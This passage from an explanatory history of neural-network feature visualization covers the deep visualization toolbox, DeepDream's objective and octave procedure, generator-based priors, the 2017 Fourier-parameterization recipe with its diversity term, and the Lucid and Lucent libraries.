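Each regularizer has at least one setting, and a setting that works well alone may be too strong in combination. The team made images with 300 random combinations, looked through them and kept four:

| Combination | Decay per step | Blur width in pixels | Steps between blurs | Smallest-norm pixels clipped | Smallest-contribution pixels clipped |
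|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | no blur | 20% | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

Combination B shrinks the image by 30% at every step. After ten steps, less than 3% of any one change is left, so only patterns that the gradient keeps renewing remain. B uses no blur, so its images show fine detail. Combination A leaves a few important regions on an otherwise blank image. Yosinski and colleagues considered C the best single choice and used it for most of the published pictures. C has almost no decay and no clipping, so blur was the main regularizer in those pictures. They still recommended looking at all four combinations together, since each brings out something different.

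They reported that one could guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case. But they had chosen the settings because the images looked recognizable, and they hand-picked many of the paper's examples. They didn't test whether people outside the project could guess the classes. They did publish an image for every channel in the five convolutional layers, so readers can see the less impressive ones too.

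### Faces, text and flowers

The best-known unit in the toolbox is channel 151 of conv5, which responds to faces. Its top nine dataset examples all show human faces. When Yosinski and colleagues tried other inputs, the channel also responded to lions and to a cat named Freckles. A user at the webcam could lean in, turn sideways or change the lighting, and the bright spot would follow the face.

The team found channels that detect faces and text, although ImageNet's competition set has no category for either. They also found channels for shoulders, wheels, fruit and flowers. They explained that training favors any feature that gives useful partial information for a later decision, whether or not it has a label. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 2014 in networks trained only to recognize types of scene, which contained detectors for chairs, books and sofas.

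Channel 2 of conv5 shows why several panels are better than one. Its top nine training images are all dog faces, and so are the deconvnet pictures, which the program derives from those nine images. Those panels alone would suggest that the channel detects only dog faces. But it also responded to the flowers in a live picture of the cat on a flowered blanket, and the synthetic images partly showed this second response.

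The live view also revealed an instability that still photographs might have hidden. When the camera was pointed at a person in a room, the network could not classify the scene correctly, because its 1,000 categories leave out most common household objects. The team expected low probabilities that stayed steady as long as the scene did. The probabilities were low but jumped around, often because of camera noise alone. The last three layers were all this sensitive, while much of the computation in the earlier layers, including the face detector in conv5, was more stable.

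Yosinski and colleagues concluded from the channels they looked at that the later convolutional layers use a fairly local code, in which single channels correspond to natural parts such as wheels and faces. Szegedy and colleagues held instead that individual units have no special status. The toolbox couldn't settle the disagreement because it had no random directions to compare the channels with. Yosinski's team also didn't count how many channels were interpretable, and acknowledged that not all of them matched natural parts.

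They also concluded, partly revising the fooling paper, that a network that recognizes jaguars may have learned something about their four legs as well as their spots. Earlier pictures may have failed to show this because their priors were too weak. Some of the new class images had large-scale structure, such as beetles with coordinated parts more than 100 pixels across. The operations used to make these images mostly act on single pixels or small neighborhoods, so the arrangement of the parts probably came from the network. However, the evidence is a set of selected examples, and many images made with hand-written priors still showed scattered pieces, like the bell peppers in the previous section.

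### How DeepDream works

Alexander Mordvintsev, a computer vision specialist at Google in Zurich, created DeepDream. According to The MIT Press Reader's *DeepDream*, his official job was on a team that kept spam and pornography out of search results. Miller, in *A Google researcher looks into the mind of a computer*, dates the idea to the early hours of May 18, 2015, when Mordvintsev woke thinking he had heard an intruder. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published the first pictures in *Inceptionism*, on Google's research blog, on June 18.

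Most earlier work had asked for an image of a particular unit or class. DeepDream takes a photograph and a whole layer, and increases

a(x) = ½ · Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²

where the sum covers every neuron in the layer. The gradient is

∂a/∂x = Σᵢ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

so each neuron pulls on the pixels in proportion to how active it already is. A neuron with an activation of zero has no influence. Strong responses therefore grow, often at the expense of weaker ones.

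To see the effect of the squares, take two neurons that respond to the same patch of cloud, a "dog" neuron with an activation of 4 and a "bird" neuron with an activation of 1. Suppose that there is only one way to change the patch, and that it lowers one neuron's activation by as much as it raises the other's. With a step size of 0.1, the program changes both by a tenth of the difference between them:

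| Step | Dog neuron | Bird neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 5.09 | 0 |

After three steps, the bird is gone and the dog is stronger. If the program maximized the plain sum of the two activations, the gains and losses would cancel and the patch would not change.

The code in Google's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* uses GoogLeNet and applies this objective as follows:

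1. Make smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the last, for four sizes in all. Google calls these octaves. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the smallest is about 373 pixels wide.
2. Starting with the smallest copy, shift the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. Whatever leaves one side comes back in on the opposite side. Random shifts later became a standard way to suppress noise.
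3. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer, by default the output of the module that this reference calls mixed4c.
4. Compute the gradient and rescale it so that pixel values change by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. Add it to the image, then undo the shift and cut off any values outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Subtract the original copy to isolate the new detail, enlarge that detail and add it to the next larger copy. Return to step 2 and continue until the full-size image is done.

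A neuron always covers the same number of pixels, so working on copies of different sizes produces features of different sizes. A snout that the program draws in the smallest copy ends up about 2.7 times as wide in the final picture, and later rounds add smaller features, sometimes including more snouts.

Choosing an early layer adds strokes and simple ornaments to the image, while choosing a later one adds animal parts or whole objects. A user can also supply a second photograph as a guide. For each position in the image, the program compares its activations with those at every position in the guide and picks the one with the largest dot product. It then increases that dot product instead of the sum of squares, so a guide photograph of flowers leads to flowery detail in the sky.

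### Why animals appear everywhere

DeepDream's best-known pictures are full of dogs, birds and eyes, even when the original photograph shows an empty sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues explained that their network had been trained mostly on images of animals. Telling ImageNet's dog breeds apart takes many features for fur, ears and muzzles. Nguyen and colleagues had already suggested that ImageNet networks have more units for dogs and cats than for other things, as one possible explanation for why the networks were hardest to fool on those classes.

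The objective then magnifies the imbalance. If a layer has many channels that respond to parts of dogs, one of them is likely to respond weakly to the edge of a cloud. The program changes the image to strengthen that response, so the cloud looks more like a dog and the channel responds more strongly on the next pass.

The dreams changed with the training data, which supports this account. When the Google team used a version of GoogLeNet trained on MIT's collection of photographs of places, the dreams filled with buildings and arches. The network's design was the same, so the training images probably explain most of the difference. The starting photograph also matters. In the team's examples, horizons tended to turn into towers and pagodas, and leaves into birds and insects.

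A program can also run DeepDream repeatedly on its own output, enlarging the picture by about 5% each time. After enough rounds nothing is left of the original photograph, so the program can just as well start from noise. Google noted that some patterns kept coming back, as if many different starting points led to the same few results. How often dogs appear in these pictures is therefore a poor measure of how many dog channels the network has, because it also depends on which patterns displace others in the picture.

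### Dumbbells with arms

*Inceptionism* also contained a more conventional experiment, which was the most informative part for checking a network. The team generated images of single classes from noise, constraining neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but every one had a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

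These images are better evidence that the network uses the arms than the training photographs are. A preference for smooth pixels doesn't favor arms, so the optimizer must have produced them because they raised the score.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) later put the observation to a numerical test. The method starts with a small set of pictures of a concept, in this case about 30 pictures of arms, and records the activations that they produce in one layer. A simple classifier learns to separate these from the activations for random pictures, which gives a direction v in the layer's activation space that points toward "arms". The program then takes photographs of dumbbells and calculates

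S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations for photograph x and h is the dumbbell score as a function of those activations. A positive S means that a small step toward "arms" would raise the dumbbell score. The concept's overall score is the fraction of dumbbell photographs for which S is positive. Because even a meaningless direction gives some score, the method repeats the process with many different sets of random pictures and keeps only concepts whose scores differ consistently from one half.

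In tests on widely used Inception networks, "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts tried. This agrees with the dumbbell pictures in *Inceptionism*, but those may come from a different network, since *Inceptionism* doesn't identify the one it used.

Neither result shows that the network would mistake a bare arm for a dumbbell. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of ImageNet classifiers, calls an accidental feature harmful when it can trigger the class by itself, as when a classifier labels a bird feeder "hummingbird" with no hummingbird present. Ordinary test scores may not expose such errors, because the test photographs usually contain the same coincidences as the training photographs. The class image can prompt a researcher to investigate the dumbbell problem, but finding out how serious it was would require testing the network on arms without dumbbells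 and dumbbells without arms.

### Public reception

After questions from programmers and artists, the Google team released its code on July 1, 2015, in a second post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, *DeepDream* (2015). The team asked people to tag their pictures #deepdream. Within weeks, websites were processing photographs for people who couldn't run the code themselves, including sites from Psychic VR Lab and the entrepreneur Zain Shah. Artnome (2018), a site about art and data, recalled that for a month or so the images were all over social media and the major news outlets. Google's 2018 announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* credited DeepDream with starting "a small art movement". Google has since retired the code, and its *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023.

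The dogs in DeepDream's pictures appear because the program changes the photograph dozens of times to strengthen the network's faint responses. They aren't classification errors, and the network might well have classified the original sky correctly. Some of the coverage was misleading about this. Popular Science's *Now You Can Turn Your Photos Into Computerized Nightmares With ‘Deep Dream’* described a program that sometimes gets things wrong and finds dog faces where there are none.

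### What each tool could tell a researcher

The toolbox was useful for investigating particular channels. Someone who suspected that a channel detected faces could cover their face with a hand, see whether the activation dropped, and then check the result against the synthetic images and the training photographs. The panels have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one picture. However, the user had to choose which of the hundreds of channels to look at, and a face detector is more memorable than a channel with no clear specialty.

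DeepDream gave an impression of a whole layer, and could show, for example, that one layer responded to strokes and another to animal parts. *Feature Visualization* also treats the DeepDream objective as a way to find images that a whole layer responds to, and uses the channel objective for most of its own pictures. A DeepDream image doesn't identify which channels produced a particular snout in it. It also can't show that a layer lacks a feature, because a feature that the photograph never triggers stays at zero and has no effect on the image.

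Researchers later got more specific results from the same procedure by changing what it maximizes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* applied it to directions for concepts such as "corgi" and "knitted texture", starting from random images, and obtained recognizable patterns. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) did the same in successive layers of ResNet-50, a later ImageNet classifier, by maximizing the dot product between a layer's activations and a concept's direction. For "car", the earlier layers produced clusters of box-like shapes with no recognizable car, and the later ones produced whole sections of cars.

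## Making the images legible: learned priors, the 2017 recipe and the Lucid library, 2016 to 2018

The toolbox blurred its images to remove noise, and DeepDream shifted them at random. Both tricks helped, but many images still had unnatural colors and scattered pieces of objects. Researchers tried two remedies from 2016 to 2018. Anh Nguyen's group generated the images with a second neural network, which made them look almost like photographs. A team at Google kept to simple mathematical constraints and found that the results depended heavily on which numbers the optimizer adjusted. The Google team's recipe became standard, and its code became a library called Lucid.

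### Where the noise comes from

The noise consists of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or color changes every pixel or two. *Feature Visualization* reports that plain gradient ascent fills an image with them even when the step size is carefully tuned. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit detects also appears, but the noise dominates.

Part of the cause is layers that shrink the activation maps, such as convolutions with a stride (the distance a filter moves each time) of two pixels or more. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explained in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* how such a layer distorts the gradient. To compute the gradient for the pixels, the program spreads each neuron's gradient over the patch it covers. These patches overlap unevenly if the filter's width isn't a multiple of the stride.

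A filter three pixels wide, applied to a row of seven pixels with a stride of 2, gives three neurons, which cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. If the filter's weights are all 1 and the three neurons matter equally to the chosen unit, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Away from the ends, every other pixel gets twice the gradient of its neighbors, whatever the image shows. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels get four times as much as others.

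A similar pattern can appear without overlap. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 by 2 filter with a stride of 2 covers each pixel once. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so in every block of four pixels the gradient brightens three and darkens one. The extreme case is a 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 2, which skips three quarters of the positions and gives them no gradient. ResNet-50 contains such filters, according to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023).

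Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise, because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each neighborhood. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues followed the gradient backward through ResNet-50 and found that the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the neighborhood, greatly reduced the high-frequency content. The same jumps appeared in an untrained ResNet-50, so this part of the noise comes from the network's design and not from what it learned. The study was about attribution maps, which use the same gradient.

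Training also seems to affect the noise. Yosinski and colleagues had traced some of it to the large weights that connect later units to finely patterned filters. *Feature Visualization* also links it to adversarial examples. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that the noise is less common in networks trained to withstand such examples. So an ordinary network does respond to these patterns, though photographs rarely contain them, and the noise isn't just an error in the gradient.

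### From no constraint to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* arranges the ways of dealing with noise by how strongly they constrain the image:

| Constraint | How it works | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The program follows the gradient alone | Only the network shapes the picture | People see mostly noise |
| Frequency penalty | The program blurs the image or penalizes differences between neighboring pixels | Less noise | Real edges fade too |
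| Transformation robustness | The program shifts, turns or resizes the image before each step | Patterns that work in only one exact position disappear | May hide a real sensitivity to position or angle |
| Learned prior | A model trained on photographs limits or guides the image | The most realistic synthetic pictures | Details may come from that model |
| Real photographs | The researcher looks at top dataset examples | Complete realism | Things that merely accompany the cause appear too |

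A common frequency penalty is total variation, which can be computed by summing the squared differences between neighboring pixels. It is 3 for a row of alternating pixels (0, 1, 0, 1), 1 for a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1), and ⅓ for a smooth ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The penalty discourages the alternating pattern most, but it also favors the ramp over the edge. In 2016 Mike Tyka, one of the Google researchers behind DeepDream, replaced blurring with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbors of similar color.

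In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe most of this range with a single update rule:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The first term makes the chosen unit more active relative to the others in its layer. The second makes the image more probable as an image, and the random noise adds variety. With ε₂ and the noise at zero, the rule produces fooling images. Simonyan and colleagues used a simple version of the second term, which shrinks pixel values. Blur and total variation are somewhat better guesses at p(x), but they depend only on how nearby pixels relate, so they can't favor one whole pepper over five pieces of pepper. Learning p(x) from photographs was an obvious next step.

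### One picture for each facet

Even a legible picture can mislead if the unit responds to several kinds of image. An ImageNet classifier's "grocery store" output has to respond to rows of fruit and to a storefront seen from the parking lot. A search that starts from noise isn't steered toward either one, so part of the image may come to look like fruit and another part like a storefront.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called these kinds of image facets and made a separate picture for each. For a class output in a close relative of AlexNet, the procedure was:

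1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the second-to-last layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, then to two, so that similar images end up close together on a map. The team used principal component analysis for the first compression and a method called t-SNE for the second.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
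4. Average the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximization from that blurry average instead of from noise, using total variation and random shifts as constraints.

The "grocery store" pictures included produce of different colors, a scene with a cashier, and the outside of a store. The "bow tie" pictures included one person, two people, and a cat wearing bow ties. For units inside the network, the team clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most, and found that later units had more facets than earlier ones. Some "grocery store" pictures scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store", probably because many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit.

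The team also tried to prevent repeated objects. They pointed out that following the gradient for "ostrich" both improves an ostrich already in the image and starts another one elsewhere. Their program first used strong smoothing, which tended to produce one blurry object in the middle, then sharpened the image while updating the central pixels more often than those near the edges. This reduced the repetition but didn't always eliminate it.

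An average of photographs gives the optimizer colors and a rough layout to start from, so some of the improvement comes from the photographs. The method also can't find a facet that the collection lacks. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) later found that methods relying on different starting images or random sampling underestimate how varied a unit's preferred images are, even in fairly early layers.

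### Searching a generator's codes

In a second project that year, Nguyen's group stopped optimizing pixels. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) instead used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The space of possible codes is the generator's latent space.

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained the generator to reverse part of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. They ran each photograph through CaffeNet up to its first fully connected layer, which gives 4,096 activations, and trained the generator to rebuild the photograph from them. The rebuilt image had to match the original's pixels and produce similar activations in CaffeNet. It also had to be classified as real by a second network, the discriminator, which was being trained to distinguish rebuilt images from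 real ones.

To picture a unit, the program fixes the generator G and the network under study, then searches for the best code h:

h* = argmaxₕ [ a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ]

The team set λ to 0.005 and limited each number in the code to a range based on the values that real photographs produce. The program computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel as before, then passes it back through the generator to find how the code should change. A small change to the code can alter many pixels together, for instance by turning a whole bird. Few codes, if any, produce isolated noisy pixels.

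Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area of the image, so the optimizer has to adjust many areas separately, without information about whether the image should contain one robin or four.

The pictures were by far the most realistic made until then, but the generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, so it might have been adding natural colors and whole objects that the unit didn't require. To test this, the team trained three new networks to distinguish 2,000 classes each. Half were the usual ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered copies of the same photographs. The team cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled them for one network, swapped the color channels for another,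 and blurred the images for the third. They then used the original generator to make pictures of each network's outputs.

Optimizing for the outputs of normal classes gave mostly normal pictures. Optimizing for those of altered classes gave cut-up objects, wrong colors or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator can therefore produce images quite unlike its training photographs when such images strongly activate a unit.

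This answers the objection for broad properties such as color and sharpness, but not for every detail. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a picture made for "lawn mower" is evidence that the unit responds to grass. That evidence is weaker with this generator than with an optimizer that starts from noise. ImageNet's lawn mowers often stand on grass, so codes that produce a mower may tend to produce grass as well. In a later survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful prior can make it unclear whether a feature comes from the prior, the network or both. Fel and colleagues go further and call the two contributions impossible to separate.

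Testing the network directly can settle a particular case. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The generator produced branches with no birds. The researchers then used Photoshop to erase the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird. This second test confirmed the fault that the synthetic images had suggested, and it did not depend on the generator.

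The generator gave good pictures for an AlexNet trained on scenes instead of objects, but worse ones for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, even though both classify more accurately than CaffeNet. This may be because the generator suits networks that resemble the one it learned to reverse, or because the gradient deteriorates as it passes through more layers. Either way, a blurry picture from ResNet-50 doesn't show that the network learned blurry features.

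The pictures of any one unit also tended to look alike and to closely resemble its top dataset examples. A follow-up method, Plug and Play Generative Networks, produced more variety by learning which codes are realistic and adding a little random noise at every step.

### The 2017 recipe

In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert changed which numbers the optimizer adjusts, a choice called the parameterization. They avoided learned priors.

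Their parameterization uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. Each wave has a frequency f (the number of times it repeats across the image) and a coefficient that sets its strength and position. A program can adjust the coefficients and compute the pixels from them.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an objective a(x), usually the activation of a whole channel.
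2. Start with small random Fourier coefficients, z.
3. Multiply each coefficient by a scale w that gets smaller as frequency increases. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to get three grids of numbers.
4. Mix the three grids into red, green and blue with a fixed matrix, and squeeze the results into the valid range for pixels.
5. Pad the image by 16 pixels, then shift it by up to 16 pixels, resize it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels, with each amount chosen at random. Crop the padding.
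6. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to z.
7. Update z and return to step 3, for 2,560 rounds in all.

Fel and colleagues write this, apart from the colors, as

z* = argmax_z E_τ[ a( τ( F⁻¹(w ⊙ z) ) ) ],  x* = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z*)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The letter τ stands for one random combination of shifts, rotation and resizing, and E_τ is the average over all such combinations. The program never computes that average exactly. It draws one combination per round, which has a similar effect over thousands of rounds.

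### Why scaling the frequencies helps

In photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones, with strength falling roughly as 1/f. Setting w = 1/f builds this into the parameterization, so coefficients of equal size give an image with about the same balance of coarse and fine waves as a photograph.

The scaling also changes how fast each wave can grow. Let c be a wave's strength in the image, so that c = z/f, and let g be the gradient ∂a/∂c. By the chain rule, the gradient for the coefficient is ∂a/∂z = g/f. A step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes z by εg/f. The image changes by 1/f times that amount:

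Δc = εg/f²

If the gradient g is the same for three waves and εg = 1, one step has these effects:

| Frequency f | Change in coefficient z | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The wave at frequency 1 grows 10,000 times as fast as the one at frequency 100. With ordinary pixels, the two would grow equally fast.

The ratio was smaller in practice because the team used Adam, an optimizer that divides each number's step by a running estimate of how large that number's gradients have been. This roughly cancels the first factor of 1/f, so both coefficients change by similar amounts. The second factor remains, so the coarse wave grows about 100 times as fast.

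A blur weakens every fine wave at every step, including those that make up a real edge. Scaling the coefficients only slows changes to the fine waves, so an edge can still form if the gradient keeps pointing toward it, while noise that changes from step to step has little time to build up. This technique, known in optimization theory as preconditioning, changes the path that the search takes but not which images are peaks of the activation.

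Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they ran it for exponentially longer, which suggests it was just slow. But preconditioning reduced high-frequency patterns even with every other constraint turned off, which suggests it also changes where the search ends up. The distinction matters little in practice for a search that stops after 2,560 steps, well before reaching a peak.

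The official Lucid tutorial compares two ways of optimizing an image for one InceptionV1 channel. After 512 steps, optimizing pixels gave an objective value of 809, and optimizing Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colors gave 1,191. These are single runs, but the smoother parameterization didn't reduce activation here. Researchers still optimize Fourier coefficients, as in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

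### Decorrelating the colors

The Fourier transform removes the correlation between neighboring pixels but not between colors. In photographs, a pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green and blue too, because all three rise with brightness. The team measured these color correlations in the training images as a matrix C and used a Cholesky decomposition to find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = C. For each position, the program optimizes a vector u of three independent numbers and computes the color as Lu.

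Suppose there were only two colors, red and green, with a correlation of 0.9. Then

C = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and L ≈ [1, 0; 0.9, 0.44]

where a semicolon starts a new row. If the gradient for the color is g, plain gradient ascent on u changes the color in proportion to LLᵀg, which is Cg. A gradient of (1, 1), toward a brighter pixel, gives a change of (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), toward a redder and less green pixel, gives only (0.1, −0.1). Brightness changes 19 times as fast as the contrast between the two colors. Strong colors can still appear, but the gradient has to favor them consistently.

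### Random shifts, rotations and resizing

The random transformations in step 5 penalize patterns that work in only one exact position. A checkerboard that lines up with a layer's stride loses most of its effect if the image moves by one pixel, whereas a patch of fur still looks like fur. The shifts also spread the excess gradient across the image, because the pixels that receive it change from round to round. Odena and colleagues compared DeepDream images made with and without random shifts, and found severe artifacts in the version without them.

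The Lucid tutorial shows how much activation these constraints cost. It pictures the same channel, number 476 in module mixed4a, with different transformations, and prints the objective after 512 rounds:

| Transformations | Objective value |
|---|---|
| None | 2,420 |
| Shifts of up to 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| Lucid's default set | 1,151 |
| A set with stronger resizing, up to about 20% | 1,196 |

The unconstrained image scores about twice as high as the default one, so the image that excites a unit most isn't the most informative one. A feature visualization made with the default method is therefore an image that keeps the activation fairly high under small disturbances that the researcher chooses, rather than a true maximum.

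That decision is partly a matter of taste. Fel and colleagues say that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. They found that no amount was enough for some newer designs, including vision transformers, which don't rely on convolution, and a later version of ResNet-50. Fine patterns eventually appeared despite the frequency scaling. The recipe's success on InceptionV1 therefore doesn't guarantee legible pictures of other networks.

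### The diversity term

The recipe still gives one image per run, which may show only one facet. To show several facets, the program optimizes a batch of images together, with a term in the objective that rewards differences between them.

Comparing pixels would be a poor way to measure difference, because the same dog's face shifted to the left would count as new. Olah and colleagues borrowed a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. For each image they computed a Gram matrix G, with one row and one column per channel in a layer:

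Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Aᵢ(p) · Aⱼ(p)

Here Aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places, wherever in the image those places are. The diversity term is then

D = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} ( vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) ) / ( ‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖ )

where a and b stand for images in the batch and vec writes a matrix as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. The minus sign makes D largest when the images have little in common.

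Suppose a layer has two channels, for fur and eyes, and two positions. The first image has fur on the left with an activation of 1 and an eye on the right with an activation of 2. Its Gram matrix is [1, 0; 0, 4]. Its mirror image has the same matrix, so the cosine between the two is 1 and mirroring does not improve D. An image with fur at both positions, each with an activation of 2, and no eye has the matrix [8, 0; 0, 0]. Its cosine with the first image is 8/(√17 · 8), or about 0.24. The optimizer can therefore improve D by dropping the eye, as long as the chosen unit stays active without it.

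The team's example was channel 143 of mixed4a. A single optimized image showed two eyes below downward-curving edges, so a viewer might conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. Eyes and head shape were evidently not necessary, but the images shared a furry texture. The team then looked at the channel's top dataset examples, which were mostly consistent with a response to fur. They included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

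The photographs were a necessary check because, as Olah and colleagues warn, the diversity term can make objects unrelated to the channel, such as eyes, appear. An image without eyes that still activates the channel is good evidence that the channel doesn't need eyes, but an image with eyes is weaker evidence that the channel responds to them.

The diversity term can also divide what a unit responds to in unnatural ways. For a channel in mixed5a that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball but didn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf and tennis balls. Clustering real photographs can separate them better. For another channel, the diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars, which don't suggest any single concept.

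### Lucid

Google released Lucid on March 6, 2018, together with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and described it as building on DeepDream. Mordvintsev had written the original code, and he, Olah and Schubert turned it into a library. Google also published notebooks that let people reproduce the article's pictures in a web browser without installing anything.

Lucid follows the structure of the recipe, keeping the objective, the parameterization and the transformations separate so that a user can replace one without changing the others. To visualize a channel, a user loads InceptionV1 from the library's collection of networks and calls a single function, render_vis, with only the network and a short string giving the layer and channel number. Lucid then supplies the channel objective, the Fourier parameterization with decorrelated colors and the default transformations.

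The tutorial specifies the layer's values before rectification. This avoids a common problem in which a search that starts from faint noise might get no gradient through the rectifier and make no progress.

Users can also combine objectives with a plus sign. The tutorial adds channels 465 and 476 of mixed4a to search for an image that excites both. *Feature Visualization* added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and got a black-and-white mosaic. It also showed images for random directions in activation space, which are mixtures of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had found these directions as meaningful as single neurons. In the article, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons did.

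The basic search doesn't need a library. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a post about a student project from 2021, describes a plain loop that optimizes pixels and takes about a minute on a laptop. For one channel of the VGG19 network, the result clearly showed the same feature as a published image of that channel, though the two weren't identical. Lucid mainly saved researchers the work of finding settings that suit many channels at once.

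Lucid works with version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, but not version 2. Its instructions, reproduced on Libraries.io as *Lucid*, describe it as research code that volunteers maintain. Users of Google's browser notebooks could once select the old version with a command, but Google later removed that option. The code last changed in February 2023, and the repository is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms.

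### Lucent

Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid for PyTorch, another widely used software framework, and called the result Lucent. According to Lucent's home page, Tom Lieberum later wrote documentation and developed the library further. Lucent has the same three components and the same render_vis function as Lucid.

Lucent's default transformations differ a little from those in the 2017 article. They rotate and resize the image more, by up to 10 degrees and 10%, but the two shifts are smaller, at up to 8 and 4 pixels. In Lucent's introductory guide, a search without transformations returned a plain gray image, apparently because the optimizer couldn't find a small change that helped. Starting from stronger random noise fixed the problem.

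Lucent offers parameterizations from much of the field's history. A user can optimize pixels, Fourier coefficients or the weights of a pattern generator like the one that produced the fooling images. The Fourier option uses the 1/f scaling by default. In 2020, Binxu Wang added the generator from Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 work, so a researcher can visualize one unit with and without a learned prior and see which details depend on the prior.

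Lucent's future is uncertain. Its instructions still describe it as "pre-alpha", an early, unfinished version. Ecosyste.ms lists a code change in March 2025 and doesn't mark the project as archived. But *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, the description of a modified copy for teaching, says the original seems abandoned and no longer runs with the current libraries in Google's notebooks.

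## What the pictures showed about vision networks, 2018 to 2021

Once researchers could make legible pictures of most of InceptionV1's channels, they used the pictures to work out how the network recognizes things. Chris Olah and his collaborators did much of this work between 2018 and 2021, first at Google and later at OpenAI. They usually used a picture to make a first guess about what a unit detected, which they could then check against photographs, drawn shapes and the network's weights.

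### From edges to objects

*Feature Visualization* has an appendix with pictures of every channel in InceptionV1, and the pictures change steadily with depth. They show edges in the first layer, textures in mixed3a, and more elaborate patterns in mixed4a. Parts of objects appear in mixed4b and mixed4c, and whole objects in mixed4d and mixed4e. Zeiler and Fergus had described a similar sequence in their own network, but the InceptionV1 pictures don't depend on particular photographs.

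Some of the progression follows from the network's design. A first-layer neuron takes in only 7 by 7 pixels, so it couldn't detect a dog's head whatever the network had learned. But training must explain why later neurons respond to heads and wheels in particular.

The pictures also don't show whether a unit detects an object or only a texture that usually comes with it. A synthetic picture full of dog fur and eyes, for example, is compatible with either. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a long-running disagreement about this. Some researchers take it for granted that networks contain detectors for things like ears and wheels. Others think that networks rely mostly on texture and small local patterns, and that people have misread the apparent object detectors.

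### How an activation atlas works

A picture of a single channel also says little about how channels work together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared single neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader much less about English than common words do. They wanted to show the combinations of activations that photographs actually produce. Their method has five steps:

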